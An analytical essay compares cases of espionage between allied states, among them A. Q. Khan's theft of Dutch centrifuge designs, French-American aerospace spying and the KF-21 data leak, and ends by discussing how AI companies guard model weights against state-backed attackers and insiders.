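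The French press played up the affair. The Press' *French Warned Of American Spies* (1965) summarises an article in the left-wing weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur*, which claimed that French security services knew of more than 60 CIA agents in the country and had warned electronics firms and others against taking on trainees. A Gaullist weekly suggested that the Americans were mapping places in Europe to bomb if the Soviet Union drove them off the continent.

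In March 1966 de Gaulle announced that France was leaving NATO's integrated command, and he ordered American forces out of the country. He had been taking French forces out of NATO's command since 1959, so the blog overstates the role of Smith's Voodoo flight when it blames the flight for his decision. French officials did use the flight in 1965 to argue that NATO's rules paid too little respect to its members' sovereignty.

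### Abdul Qadeer Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

Pakistan wanted to build its own enrichment plant. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm from 1972 to 1975 and took home designs for the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium much more cheaply than diffusion.

A centrifuge is a thin-walled tube that spins uranium hexafluoride at very high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules, which contain U-238, move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle richer in U-235. The separation depends on the speed of the wall. At 350 metres a second, the ratio of U-235 to U-238 is between 7 and 8 percent higher at the centre than at the wall, compared with a gain of 0.43 percent from a diffusion barrier. Weapons-grade uranium therefore takes fewer than a hundred stages, instead of the 1,700 needed with diffusion, and a small fraction of the electricity. Each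 machine handles very little gas, so a plant needs thousands of them. They have to spin for years without breaking, which depends on the alloys, bearings and balancing, and a country could spend a decade learning to get these right by trial and error.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had pooled their centrifuge work in a company, URENCO. Britain was also Pakistan's ally in CENTO, an anti-Soviet pact whose other members were Iran and Turkey. One of URENCO's three owners therefore lost secrets to a treaty ally, although the alliance did not help Khan get into the plant. The Netherlands did not belong to CENTO but was on good terms with Pakistan.

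Khan got access to centrifuge technology through an ordinary job. He had left Pakistan in 1961 to study in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, earning his doctorate in Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering consultancy. FDO was part of a larger contractor to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in URENCO, according to an extract from David Albright's book *Peddling Peril* on Simon & Schuster's website. Within a week, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Khan was visiting UCN's plant at Almelo to learn how the centrifuges worked. He had no clearance for the site, but his employers let him go there many times. His job was to strengthen the centrifuges' metal parts, which he could hardly do without seeing them.

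In the autumn of 1974 UCN needed help translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge, the G-2. Khan spoke German and knew the subject, so he spent about sixteen days at Almelo working on the translation. This gave him access to far more information than he needed as a metallurgist at a subcontractor.

Pakistan does not seem to have sent A. Q. Khan to the Netherlands as a spy. Transnational Institute's *Project Butter Factory* traces his motives to a hatred of India he developed as a boy there. Pakistan lost its eastern half in the war of 1971, a few months before he joined his Dutch employer, FDO. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering his help. He left for Pakistan on holiday in December 1975 and did not return to his job.

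It is uncertain exactly which designs Khan took. According to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, people had long assumed that he stole three, known as CNOR, SNOR and G-2. The trade publication *Nuclear Fuel* later concluded that know-how from a fourth, more advanced machine, the Dutch 4-M, had also reached Pakistan, because parts of Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge resembled it. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo* summarises a secret Dutch government report of July 1979, which the Dutch radio programme *Argos* obtained in 2005. The report found that Khan had been able to copy the 4-M technology at FDO. That opportunity and the resemblance between the machines make it quite likely that he stole the 4-M technology, though they do not prove it.

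The Dutch had several warnings. According to the Carnegie Endowment's chronology, their intelligence service began watching Khan soon after he started at FDO, because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his own projects. Frits Veerman, an FDO photographer who shared an office with him, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported it. In October 1975 FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work. After returning to Pakistan, Khan wrote to Veerman and others asking for more technical details. In *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the Dutch Socialist Party, Veerman recalls that he was told to burn the letters and keep quiet, and that he refused.

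FDO had reasons not to listen to Veerman. It had let an uncleared employee into a secret plant, and it would have had to explain this to UCN and the government.

The Dutch government also kept the matter from its partners. The British and West Germans apparently learned of it only in 1979, after the German television channel ZDF broadcast the story. In a House of Commons debate that December, the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had said nothing for four years and why URENCO's joint committee of the three governments did not have the Dutch report on the affair (Hansard, 1979). In January 1980 Margaret Thatcher told him that Britain had received a copy in confidence. She added that the report examined, among other issues, how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

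The Dutch parliament received its own version on 29 February 1980, with so much removed that it did not mention the 4-M. If the British copy was the full one, British ministers knew more about the loss than Dutch members of parliament.

In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. The charge was based on letters he had sent from Pakistan asking for secret information, though people often describe the conviction as one for stealing the centrifuge designs. The letters were much easier to prove than the copying of the designs, since the prosecution had them on paper. In 1985 an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not properly served Khan with the summons. SP calls this a technicality and says a retrial would have been the logical next step, but Khan was never retried.

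In August 2005, the former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers told *Argos* that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan in 1975, and again in 1986, because the agency wanted to follow him and learn more. Lubbers had been economics minister in 1975, with responsibility for the Dutch share of the centrifuge project, and prime minister in 1986.

For the same reason, he had something to gain from the story, which shifts the blame for a Dutch failure to Washington. He was speaking thirty years after the first of these events, and no document recording the CIA's request seems to have come out. The claim about 1986 is easier to believe than the one about 1975. By 1986 the United States needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan and was already playing down its nuclear programme. The CIA had less reason to make such a request in 1975, though it might still have thought that watching Khan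 was more useful than arresting him.

A few weeks after Lubbers spoke, Anita Leeser, the judge who had sentenced Khan, said that the court's files on him had disappeared and that she suspected the CIA. Courts do lose old files, so the disappearance is weak evidence of American involvement. The known facts are consistent with an American request, but also with an embarrassed company and government that hoped the problem would stay in Pakistan.

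Dutch firms continued to supply Khan, and one of them, Van Doorne's Transmissie, made tubes for his centrifuges. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. The P-1 centrifuge that Iran and Libya bought was derived from the centrifuges at Almelo.

### France and the United States spy on each other's aerospace business

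American officials and politicians in the early 1990s regarded France as the most aggressive spy among their allies, at least against companies. This spying may have started with de Gaulle. Philippe de Vosjoli, who had been the French secret service's liaison officer in Washington for 13 years, claimed in 1968 that de Gaulle had ordered the service to start spying on the United States at the end of 1962. The targets were to include American missiles and their launching sites, according to Papers Past's *French Spied On U.S*. De Vosjoli had broken with his service by then and was hardly neutral, but The Seattle Times' *Boeing Called A Target Of French Spy Effort* (1993) also dates France's interest in American technology to the Kennedy years, when Washington refused to give de Gaulle details of its rocket programme.

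In April 1993 a 21-page French document, stamped as confidential defence material, appeared in the American press. It listed American industrial secrets that France wanted. One item was the HS601, a communications satellite made by Hughes Aircraft. Tech Monitor dates the document to about 1990. The Independent's *Business spy war erupts between US and France* describes it as a master plan for French spies working in the United States under diplomatic or consular cover.

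Boeing was another prime target. The Independent reports that the section on Boeing advised agents to seek information on its dispute with Airbus, the European aircraft maker in which France had a large share. This information could have helped Airbus and the European governments argue their case about subsidies or price their bids, though it would not have helped anyone build an aircraft.

The CIA warned the companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Cancels Plans to Participate in Air Show* counts 49 of them, while Tech Monitor counts more than 70, including financial firms. The lower figure may cover only the aerospace and defence companies. Hughes withdrew from the Paris Air Show in June. Its chairman, Michael Armstrong, called the CIA's tip "the last straw", but also said someone still had to verify the documents.

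Hughes had another grievance, having just lost a $258 million satellite contract in the Arab world to French competitors. The press reports don't show that stolen information helped the French win it. The list shows what someone in the French government wanted, but not whether anyone got it. There is better evidence that France used such methods in general. Robert Gates, who had run the CIA until that January, said the French planted moles in American companies and searched the briefcases of visiting businessmen. American officials had repeatedly asked them to stop, without effect.

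The French responded partly by denying the American claims. General Bernard Nicolas, a spokesman for the French aerospace industry, said the Americans were using espionage as a pretext to attack the air show. The Christian Science Monitor's *French Riled by US Claims Of Industrial Espionage* reports that French officials privately accepted spying between industrialised countries as a fact of life and thought the Americans had picked on France as an easy target.

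Pierre Marion, who headed the French foreign intelligence service in 1981 and 1982, had already defended the practice on American television in 1991. He said that France and the United States were allies in political and military matters but competitors in economics and technology. This position is coherent but hard to apply to aerospace, because firms like Hughes made missiles and radars as well as commercial satellites, and a mole who could copy the commercial files could often copy the military ones too.

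American authorities rarely took such cases to court. The Seattle Times counted only two minor prosecutions for international industrial espionage, and blamed lax laws and companies that did not want to bring charges. In 1996 Congress made it a federal crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government.

In February 1995 France accused five Americans, four of them CIA officers, of economic spying in Paris. *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) describes the target as the French government, and reports at the time said that the CIA wanted to know France's position in trade talks. The accusation came at a convenient time for the French prime minister, who was running for president that spring. But the Clinton administration was also misleading when it tried to play the affair down. By October American officials were admitting that the affair had severely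 hampered the CIA.

In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the US National Security Agency had intercepted faxes and telephone calls between Airbus, the Saudi national airline and the Saudi government. The intercepts reportedly showed Airbus agents offering bribes to a Saudi official. The agency passed the information to American officials who were promoting Boeing and McDonnell Douglas for a Saudi aircraft order. The two firms won the order, worth about $6 billion, in 1994. The British journalist Duncan Campbell repeated the story in a report for the European Parliament and added a similar one about Brazil, where the French firm Thomson-CSF lost a surveillance contract of more than $1 billion to the American firm Raytheon.

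James Woolsey, who had run the CIA from 1993 to January 1995, answered these charges in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2000. He acknowledged that the United States spied on European companies and wrote that it did so because they paid bribes, often to make up for products that were more expensive or less advanced than American ones. He added that most European technology was not worth stealing. According to Woolsey, when American intelligence caught a company bribing, it told the government that was taking the bribes and did not tell the competing American firms.

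The defence is stronger than it may sound, because since 1977 American companies had risked prosecution for bribing foreign officials, while several European countries still let companies deduct such bribes from their taxes in the 1990s. A firm that loses a contract because its bribe was exposed has not had its technology stolen, whereas the French list included the details of a satellite among the information sought.

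But Woolsey's distinction between governments and companies matters less than he suggested. If American officials use intercepts to block an Airbus sale, Boeing profits whether or not anyone there reads them. American intelligence also chose which bribes to expose, and it had no obvious reason to look as hard at American bidders. Bribery doesn't explain the Paris operation either, which was about trade policy. In 2015 WikiLeaks published what it said was a 2012 NSA order for information on French export contracts worth more than $200 million, whether or not corruption was suspected. Other leaked documents showed that the NSA had spied on three French presidents (DW, *Is Israel spying on US?*, 2026).

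France and the United States spied on each other's aerospace business. The public record suggests that France was more interested in technology and the United States in negotiations and sales, as one would expect given that the United States was ahead in most of the technology. However, the record comes mainly from American leaks about France and European reports about the United States, and each side had an interest in making the other look bad.

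### The KF-21 fighter

The KF-21 is South Korea's first home-grown supersonic fighter. Indonesia, a partner in its development, had agreed to pay about a fifth of the development cost in return for technology, a prototype and the right to build the aircraft in Indonesia. Indonesian engineers had worked on the project since 2016, according to Antara's *Indonesia monitors probe on KF-21 jet data leak against two engineers*, but left when the Covid pandemic began. In August 2021 South Korea's arms procurement agency announced that 32 of them were preparing to return, and Janes reported that the number would grow to about 100 by the end of the year. They worked at the Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) factory in Sacheon.

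On 17 January 2024, staff at KAI caught an Indonesian engineer leaving with about eight USB drives. He was reportedly using a separate entrance for outsiders and Indonesians and meant to hand the drives to someone else. The procurement agency investigated with the National Intelligence Service and military counterintelligence. In February it passed the case to the police, as The Korea Daily's *Police to investigate Indonesian engineer for suspected jetfighter tech theft* reports. South Korea banned the engineer and a colleague from leaving the country.

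Reports disagree about what was on the drives. The Asia Business Daily's *Indonesian Engineer Caught Leaking USB Data Externally* cites an early finding that the drives held compilations of the Indonesian staff's daily reports and no direct aircraft technology. Defence Security Asia, a less reliable source, writes that investigators suspected the engineers of having 4,000 to 6,000 pieces of confidential data on a drive.

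The two descriptions may refer to the same files. If 32 engineers each write one report every working day, they produce 6,000 reports in about nine months, so a large number of confidential documents could be quite dull. They could still save a new manufacturer time, because a daily report may record which tests failed and how the Koreans fixed the problem. Nobody outside the investigation knows how detailed these reports were.

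The police made slow progress. About four months after the case began, a government official said that the Indonesian technicians had replaced their phones with foreign-made ones while at home during the pandemic, and that investigators could not get into them. Yang reports this as the main obstacle in *Why Is the Investigation into KF-21 Confidential Leak Delayed?* The technicians may have had ordinary reasons to buy new phones during more than a year at home, although the purchases look suspicious in an espionage investigation.

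The line between permitted learning and theft is also unclear. Indonesia had sent its engineers to Sacheon to acquire aircraft technology, and the Koreans had agreed to teach them. But the partnership did not entitle them to everything. Some of the aircraft's technology came from the United States, and American export rules reportedly kept the Indonesians away from parts of it. An engineer who took notes on his own work might have broken KAI's security rules while taking only what Indonesia had been promised.

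Indonesia's debts had strained the partnership well before the arrest. In October 2023 a KAI official told Janes (2023) that Indonesia still owed the project 1 trillion won, or $739 million. The Korea Times (2024) reported that people in the Korean defence industry saw the affair as a chance to end the partnership. That is a reason to be careful with the more alarming leaks about the drives, since some of the people talking to reporters wanted Indonesia out. Indonesia may have feared that it would never receive the technology it was failing to pay for, which would give it a motive, but no published evidence shows that its government ordered anyone to take data.

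Both governments tried to keep the dispute small. An Indonesian spokesman said the engineers understood the project's rules and that the two countries would handle the matter as properly as possible. Later in 2024, South Korea agreed to cut Indonesia's contribution to 600 billion won, about a third of the original sum, in exchange for transferring less technology.

Prosecutors decided not to indict five engineers from the state-owned company PT Dirgantara Indonesia, according to Kim in *KF-21 Data Leak Investigation Concludes Without Prosecution*. Kim expected the decision to make it easier to renew talks between the two countries. Seoul may have dropped the case partly for diplomatic reasons, but prosecutors may also have thought they would lose, because they had phones that nobody could read and drives that apparently held staff reports.

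## What the cases share and where they differ

Valuable technology or material almost certainly reached another country in four of the eight cases below: the Mirage drawings, the Antwerp uranium, the krytrons and the Dutch centrifuge designs. Israel received all but the last.

| Case | What was taken | Who held it | Way in | What the taker had been refused | Time to discovery | Punishment | Strength of proof |
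|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage engine, 1968–69 | Manufacturing drawings | Sulzer, Swiss licensee of a French design | Paid employee | 50 French fighters, later spare parts | About a year | 4½ years' hard labour; attaché expelled | Strong: confession and conviction |
| Apollo uranium, 1957–78 | Possibly HEU | NUMEC, an American company | Unknown; suspicion fell on managers and visitors | Reactor help without safeguards | Shortage found in 1965 | None | Shortage certain, theft unproved |
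| Plumbat, 1968 | 200 tonnes of yellowcake | Belgian minerals firm | Front company and false papers | French uranium without conditions | About seven months | None | Diversion certain, Israeli control very likely |
| Krytrons, 1979–83 | 810 switches | American maker and exporter | Purchase and false export papers | Export licence | Three or four years | 40 months in prison | Export certain, use unknown |
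| Centrifuges, 1972–75 | Enrichment designs | FDO, a Dutch subcontractor | Employee | Nothing on record | Suspected by 1975 | Four years, overturned on appeal | Theft well supported, exact designs uncertain |
| Pierrelatte, 1965 | Aerial photographs | French government | Military flight | Nothing on record | Immediate | None; American apology | Flight certain, intent doubtful |
| French spying on American aerospace, to 1993 | Satellite and aircraft data sought | American companies | Moles, searched briefcases | Rocket technology in the 1960s | Unknown | Almost none | Intent well supported, few proven thefts |
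| KF-21, 2024 | Files on about eight USB drives | Korea Aerospace Industries | Joint development | Some American technology | Caught while leaving | None | Drives certain, contents disputed |

### Refusal of supply

In three of the cases, a refusal clearly came before the illicit transfer. France was withholding 50 fighters from Israel when Frauenknecht began delivering engine drawings to the Israelis. France had also started restricting Israel's uranium five years before the *Scheersberg A* sailed. The United States had refused Smyth a licence to export krytron switches before he exported them without one.

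That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a state has little reason to steal what an ally will supply, so almost any theft will follow some kind of refusal. It is more useful to ask how often refusal leads to theft, and even Israel does not seem to have stolen every time it was refused. When France restricted its uranium, Israel bought some from Argentina, and when France withheld the Mirages, Israel bought American Phantoms. The Antwerp deception came after Argentina had indicated that any further uranium would carry safeguards.

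Khan's case does not fit the pattern of spying to get technology an ally had refused to share, because there is no record that the Dutch had turned down a Pakistani request for centrifuges. Indonesia is a doubtful fit, because its partnership with South Korea promised it fighter technology and Indonesia was the partner that had fallen behind on its payments. Even Israel fits imperfectly, since it founded LAKAM the same year France agreed to build it a large reactor.

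Saving money can be reason enough for a country to spy on an ally, even without an embargo. *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes an unnamed ally that considered it vital to make its own weapons but bought too few to sustain its arms industry, so it had to export. Stealing American technology gave it better weapons to sell without the cost of research. GAO's *Economic Espionage*, testimony from 1992, puts the savings to France, Israel and the Soviet Union at billions of dollars and many years of work.

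So refusal explains Israel's behaviour better than anyone else's, probably because few allies have been under an arms embargo while secretly building a bomb.

### Access through trust

These cases relied on trust. Frauenknecht worked at Sulzer and Khan at FDO, so neither had to break in. The Indonesian engineers in Sacheon were guests on a joint project, and Smyth was a defence consultant with a security clearance. Asmara Chemie also relied on trust to some extent, because it was a real company with money behind it.

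American counterintelligence officials describe allied spying in much the same way. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which coordinated American work against foreign spies, reported that some allies exploited their broad access to American institutions. These allies gathered information mainly through people, especially by drawing it out of them in conversation.

GAO reviewed how such access worked in practice at 14 American defence contractors with foreign owners. The contractors' work included flight controls for the B-2, F-117 and F-22 aircraft. The owners were not supposed to see classified information without a clearance and a need to know. But at several companies GAO found hundreds of visits and long stays by the owners' staff, often under valid export licences and often involving engineers. Employees had to report what they had discussed with the visitors,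 but nearly all the reports named only the people and the programme.

American citizens approved by the Pentagon sat on each company's board to guard against leaks. Most did little beyond attending four meetings a year. At two companies the guardian was also the chief executive, earning up to $50,000 for protecting the Pentagon's interests and more than $100,000 for serving the foreign-owned firm.

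The Pentagon answered that the visits complied with the law. That is not very reassuring, because a visitor with a good reason to be in the building is hard to tell from a spy. But GAO's findings concern only the opportunity for theft, since it did not determine whether any secrets had leaked.

Governments also spy on allies without using trusted insiders. American satellites photographed Pierrelatte, the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly intercepted Airbus's faxes, and Robert Gates said the French searched the briefcases of visiting businessmen. Intercepts and satellite pictures leave no missing papers or employee to arrest, so insiders may dominate the known cases partly because they are easier to catch.

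Insiders who steal documents are probably harder to catch now than in 1969, when Frauenknecht had to move two tons of material in 20 crates. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive gives the example of Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and Boeing who spied for China's aviation industry. Investigators found 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house, enough to fill nearly four filing cabinets. At two kilobytes per page of typed text, those pages would take up about 490 megabytes and fit on one CD. Engineering drawings take up more space, but even at a megabyte each, Frauenknecht's 200,000 documents would total 200 gigabytes and fit on a USB stick.

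### Contractors and third countries

A company held the material in every case except Pierrelatte, but this means little by itself because companies make most weapons and much nuclear equipment. It matters more whether the company was holding something that belonged to someone else. Sulzer had the drawings of a French state firm, FDO had the designs of a three-nation project, and NUMEC had the American government's uranium. The KF-21 contained some American technology. But the Belgian uranium was ordinary commercial stock, and krytrons were a commercial product that exposed no secret.

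A company that holds someone else's secret has less to lose from a theft than the owner does, and may have more to lose from reporting it. FDO had its own lapses to hide, and NUMEC could pay for what was missing.

American intelligence officials told GAO that they had no sign that one ally, which GAO calls Country E, was targeting American defence firms. But they worried that it might pass technology it received on to states to which the United States would not sell. Investigators had discovered large losses there in the early 1990s. A small government staff was responsible for industrial security, and business interests often overrode its concerns.

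Sometimes a foreign owner can get the technology it wants without stealing it. At two of the contractors GAO reviewed, the owners used export licences to obtain unclassified technology that the American managers did not want to share. One of these contractors later had to compete for a US Army contract against its owner, which was offering the contractor's own technology.

Pollard is an exception to this pattern because he took his documents from the US Navy. The CIA officers whom France accused in 1995 are also an exception, because they were reportedly after the French government's position in trade talks.

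### Reasons to keep quiet

The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress it had no evidence of theft at Apollo, though no one had yet looked for any. The European Commission did not tell the European Parliament about the missing 200 tonnes of uranium, and the Dutch government did not tell its centrifuge partners about Khan. Embarrassment seems to explain these silences better than friendship does, because each authority shared responsibility for the controls that had failed.

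Friendship mattered more in the krytron case. Washington accepted Israel's promises and did not penalize it, even though Smyth's indictment had already made the affair public.

Switzerland publicised the charges against Frauenknecht and expelled the Israeli attaché. France also complained openly about the Pierrelatte flight in 1965 and about CIA officers in Paris in 1995.

These governments had something to gain from publicity. Publicity helped Switzerland show Arab states that it was neutral, and it suited French politics at the time of both complaints. Perhaps governments keep quiet when a story exposes their own failures and speak up when it helps them in another dispute, though this is a guess from a handful of cases.

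Accusing an ally of spying can also provoke objections at home, sometimes justified ones. In January 1996 a magazine revealed that American defence contractors had received a warning about Israeli spies. The warning is reproduced in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Economic Espionage* (1996), the record of a hearing held a month later. It attributed Israel's success in gathering intelligence partly to "strong ethnic ties" in the United States. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, protested that this impugned American Jews. Within days the Pentagon cancelled the document, blamed a low-ranking individual at a field office, and promised not to produce similar warnings.

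The objection was justified. As the Pentagon later told the committee, a foreign service may try to exploit ethnic or religious ties, but that does not make the people it approaches more likely to betray their country. Arlen Specter, the committee's chairman, called the passage a smear. He also doubted that the memorandum was a junior official's casual work, since it described six incidents involving Israel. The Pentagon could have removed the offensive passage and kept the warning about the incidents. After an episode like this, an official would hesitate to write anything about spying by Israel.

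### Which cases become known

Exposure often depended on luck. Plumbat became public more than eight years after the voyage because a Euratom official was indiscreet, and a report of a burglary drew the FBI's attention to Smyth's company. Without these accidents, both operations might still be secret, and others like them presumably remain undiscovered.

GAO warned that companies targeted by foreign intelligence agencies may never find out. According to the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive, many victims learn of a theft only years later, and companies that discover one often don't disclose it. In 2011 no law required them to report a loss, and reporting one could frighten investors or offend a foreign customer. Academic estimates of the annual cost of economic espionage ran from $2 billion to $400 billion or more, a range the office called meaningless.

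Only five countries did the taking in the eight cases: Israel, Pakistan, Indonesia, France and the United States. Specter said at the 1996 hearing that the FBI's investigations at the time pointed to 23 countries engaged in economic espionage against the United States alone. Some of those were adversaries, but the difference between five and 23 is still large.

Several of the eight cases are also contested. In the four firmest, a company held the goods, and the taker gained access as a trusted employee or customer. Three of these four, all Israeli, followed a refusal. Only the European Commission and the Dutch government clearly tried to keep their losses secret. All four cases are more than forty years old. They show that these routes have worked, but they are far too few to show how common each one is.

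Israel accounts for half the cases in the table, partly because investigators and writers have paid them so much attention. The Apollo uranium led to inquiries by the Atomic Energy Commission, the FBI, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and GAO, followed by lawsuits over the files. Norwegian police heard about the *Scheersberg A* only because they had arrested Israeli agents for a murder. The 1996 warning to contractors also gave Israel more attention than other countries. Its covering note, apparently by a company security officer, listed France, Italy, Japan, Germany and Britain alongside Israel as industrial threats, but the attached country profile was of Israel.

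Attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because American officials have repeatedly rated Israel as one of the most aggressive spies among their allies. However, officials base these ratings partly on the same cases, so the ratings are not independent evidence.

The United States does not appear in its own ratings. DW reports that the NSA monitored German Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, and that Germany's foreign intelligence service spied on allied governments for decades. In 2023, leaked Pentagon documents suggested that American agencies had listened to internal discussions in the South Korean government. The American and South Korean governments both said the documents were largely forged.

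### The American ratings of 1996

GAO drew on intelligence agencies' assessments of five allies but did not name the allies in its report or in *Economic Espionage* (1996), its testimony to the Senate eight days later.

One agency told GAO that Country A ran the most aggressive espionage operation against the United States of any ally. Country A wanted technology for its own arms industry and to sell or trade to other countries for money, political alliances or alternative sources of arms. Its scientific intelligence organisation had paid an American government employee for classified military documents, and the authorities had caught several of its citizens stealing technology for making artillery barrels. GAO's other six examples are weaker because they are suspicions, allegations, or statements about what Country A was trying to get. For example, its agents "allegedly" stole the design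 of a classified reconnaissance system.

Country B had spied on the United States on a large scale since the 1960s, and the end of the Cold War let it put more resources into this spying. It sought technology rather than war plans. In the late 1980s it recruited agents in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms, apparently to help a struggling company at home. That company owned an American contractor with access to top secret work.

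Country C had much the same aims, but its intelligence service helped its industry less actively. Country D had no official foreign intelligence service. Its companies collected information for their own purposes, and its government obtained much of what they found.

A copy of the testimony on the Federation of American Scientists' website begins with a key that identifies A as Israel, B as France, C as Germany and D as Japan, which whoever added it described as rumour. The key is probably right about Israel and France. The testimony's account of a scientific intelligence organisation buying military documents closely matches LAKAM's use of Pollard, and a former French intelligence officer dated his country's campaign against the United States to the end of 1962. GAO's 1992 testimony also named both countries, as did Joel Brenner, a former head of the counterintelligence office, when The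 Washington Times (2011) asked him which allies spied in this way.

Even so, the office considered China and Russia the most aggressive collectors of American economic information and technology. Six of the seven cases that courts decided under the Economic Espionage Act in fiscal year 2010 had a link to China.

### The June 2026 rating of Israel

American news organisations reported in June 2026 that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had raised its rating of the Israeli espionage threat from high to critical. *Pentagon sees growing espionage threat from Israel amid Iran talks*, a New York Times article by Barnes and Schmitt, said this was higher than the rating for any other ally and for some adversaries. South Korea came closest among the allies, with a rating of high in certain situations.

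All the sources were anonymous. Dawn's *Pentagon raised threat of Israeli spying on US to highest level* (2026) describes NBC News's sources as two current American officials and one former official. One of the current officials had seen the DIA's internal message. The New York Times cited several current and former officials, some of whom may also have been NBC's sources.

Barnes and Schmitt write that the DIA drafted its report after American defence personnel in Israel discovered that someone had secretly installed software on their phones to tap their communications. The report also covers earlier incidents, in which Israeli military intelligence officers allegedly planted listening devices at DIA headquarters in 2021 and Shin Bet officers allegedly tried to plant one in a Secret Service vehicle in 2025. The officers at the headquarters had presumably entered as guests, which would make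 the 2021 incident another case of access through trust.

Israel's embassy in Washington rejected the story. *US raises Israeli espionage threat level, citing concerns over intelligence gathering* (Edelson, 2026) quotes the embassy's spokesman as saying that Israel "does not gather intelligence on American entities, let alone U.S. government officials." A White House official called the entire story false and said its source did not know what was going on. The Pentagon declined to comment.

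The embassy's denial is too sweeping to be very convincing, given that Israel once apologised for Pollard. The White House's denial is harder to judge. The administration had a reason to play down a quarrel with its partner in the war against Iran, but officials who disliked Israel's war aims had a reason to exaggerate it. Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, a German intelligence expert, told DW he was convinced that the American government had approved the leak to put pressure on Israel. DW reports no evidence for his theory, though governments do sometimes deny their own leaks.

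Threat ratings also can't be used to count thefts. Edelson describes a seven-page document in which the DIA rated Israel's capacity for human and technical intelligence collection at a critical level. The officials who spoke to NBC did not know whether any particular incident had prompted the change. The immediate effect was stricter precautions for American officials visiting Israel, many of whom already carried disposable phones and clean laptops.

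The alleged spying targeted officials and policy rather than technology. Other intelligence reports described by Barnes and Schmitt raised concerns that Israel was eavesdropping on Steve Witkoff, President Trump's chief negotiator with Iran, and on two senior Pentagon policy officials. Israel apparently wanted to know what Washington would accept in a peace deal. This has little in common with buying engine drawings from Sulzer, so the new rating is poor evidence about whether Israel still takes technology from its allies.

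## Allied states and the security of AI companies

An AI company's nearest equivalent of the Mirage drawings is a model's weights, the billions of numbers whose values are set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. GPT-4's weights reportedly take up a few terabytes, which would fit on one or two ordinary hard drives.

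AI companies' published plans do not limit the protection of this file to threats from China and other adversaries, although some American commentary comes close to that view.

### Whom AI companies say they defend against

A threat model describes the attackers an organisation defends against, what they want and what they can do. RAND drew up a general one for AI companies after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff at the leading companies and six government specialists. It sorts attackers into five categories and, for each category, defines a security level that should stop them.

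| RAND's category | Who belongs in it | Security level needed |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state hackers and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 |

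The ranking is based on skill and resources, not nationality. The British, French and Israeli services would presumably belong in the bottom two rows of the table, next to China's. Many of RAND's examples of real attacks are Chinese, Russian or North Korean, but others are American. In Operation Rubicon, for instance, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its devices. This gave them classified information from dozens of countries over several decades.

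So this threat model does cover allies, though it does not single them out.

The word "adversary" causes some confusion because diplomats use it to mean a hostile state, while security engineers use it to mean any attacker. RAND uses it for anyone trying to recruit an employee, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) uses it for people who use AI for harmful purposes. A company that writes about adversaries may therefore not have said which countries it is worried about.

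Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise alone. One recommendation is that developers of AI that could automate the work of large research teams should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including groups "backed by top-tier states", could use stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about RAND's SL4.

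Under the policy, developers would prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, but developers inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. This exemption depends on whether a potential attacker is bound by the safety rules, so a British agency would not qualify just because Britain is an American ally, and a Chinese company might qualify one day.

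This makes sense if the only worry is catastrophe, since a thief who follows the same safety rules as the victim may not endanger the public much. It makes less sense if a company also wants to protect its property. Shared regimes can also be exploited. The buyers of the Antwerp uranium avoided export controls by pretending it would stay inside the European Community.

Anthropic's earlier standards excluded some insiders working for states, which matters more for allied spying than any list of countries. In 2025 Anthropic tested its main security standard, called ASL-3, against "non-state attackers". According to a version history published by Anthropic (2026), the company narrowed the standard further in May 2025. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all "state-compromised insiders",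 meaning employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The standard would not have covered Frauenknecht, a sympathetic insider paid by a foreign state.

The 2026 policy is broader and recommends that even insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. But this is one of the recommendations Anthropic cannot promise to meet alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep or improve the ASL-3 protections, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, including from insiders.

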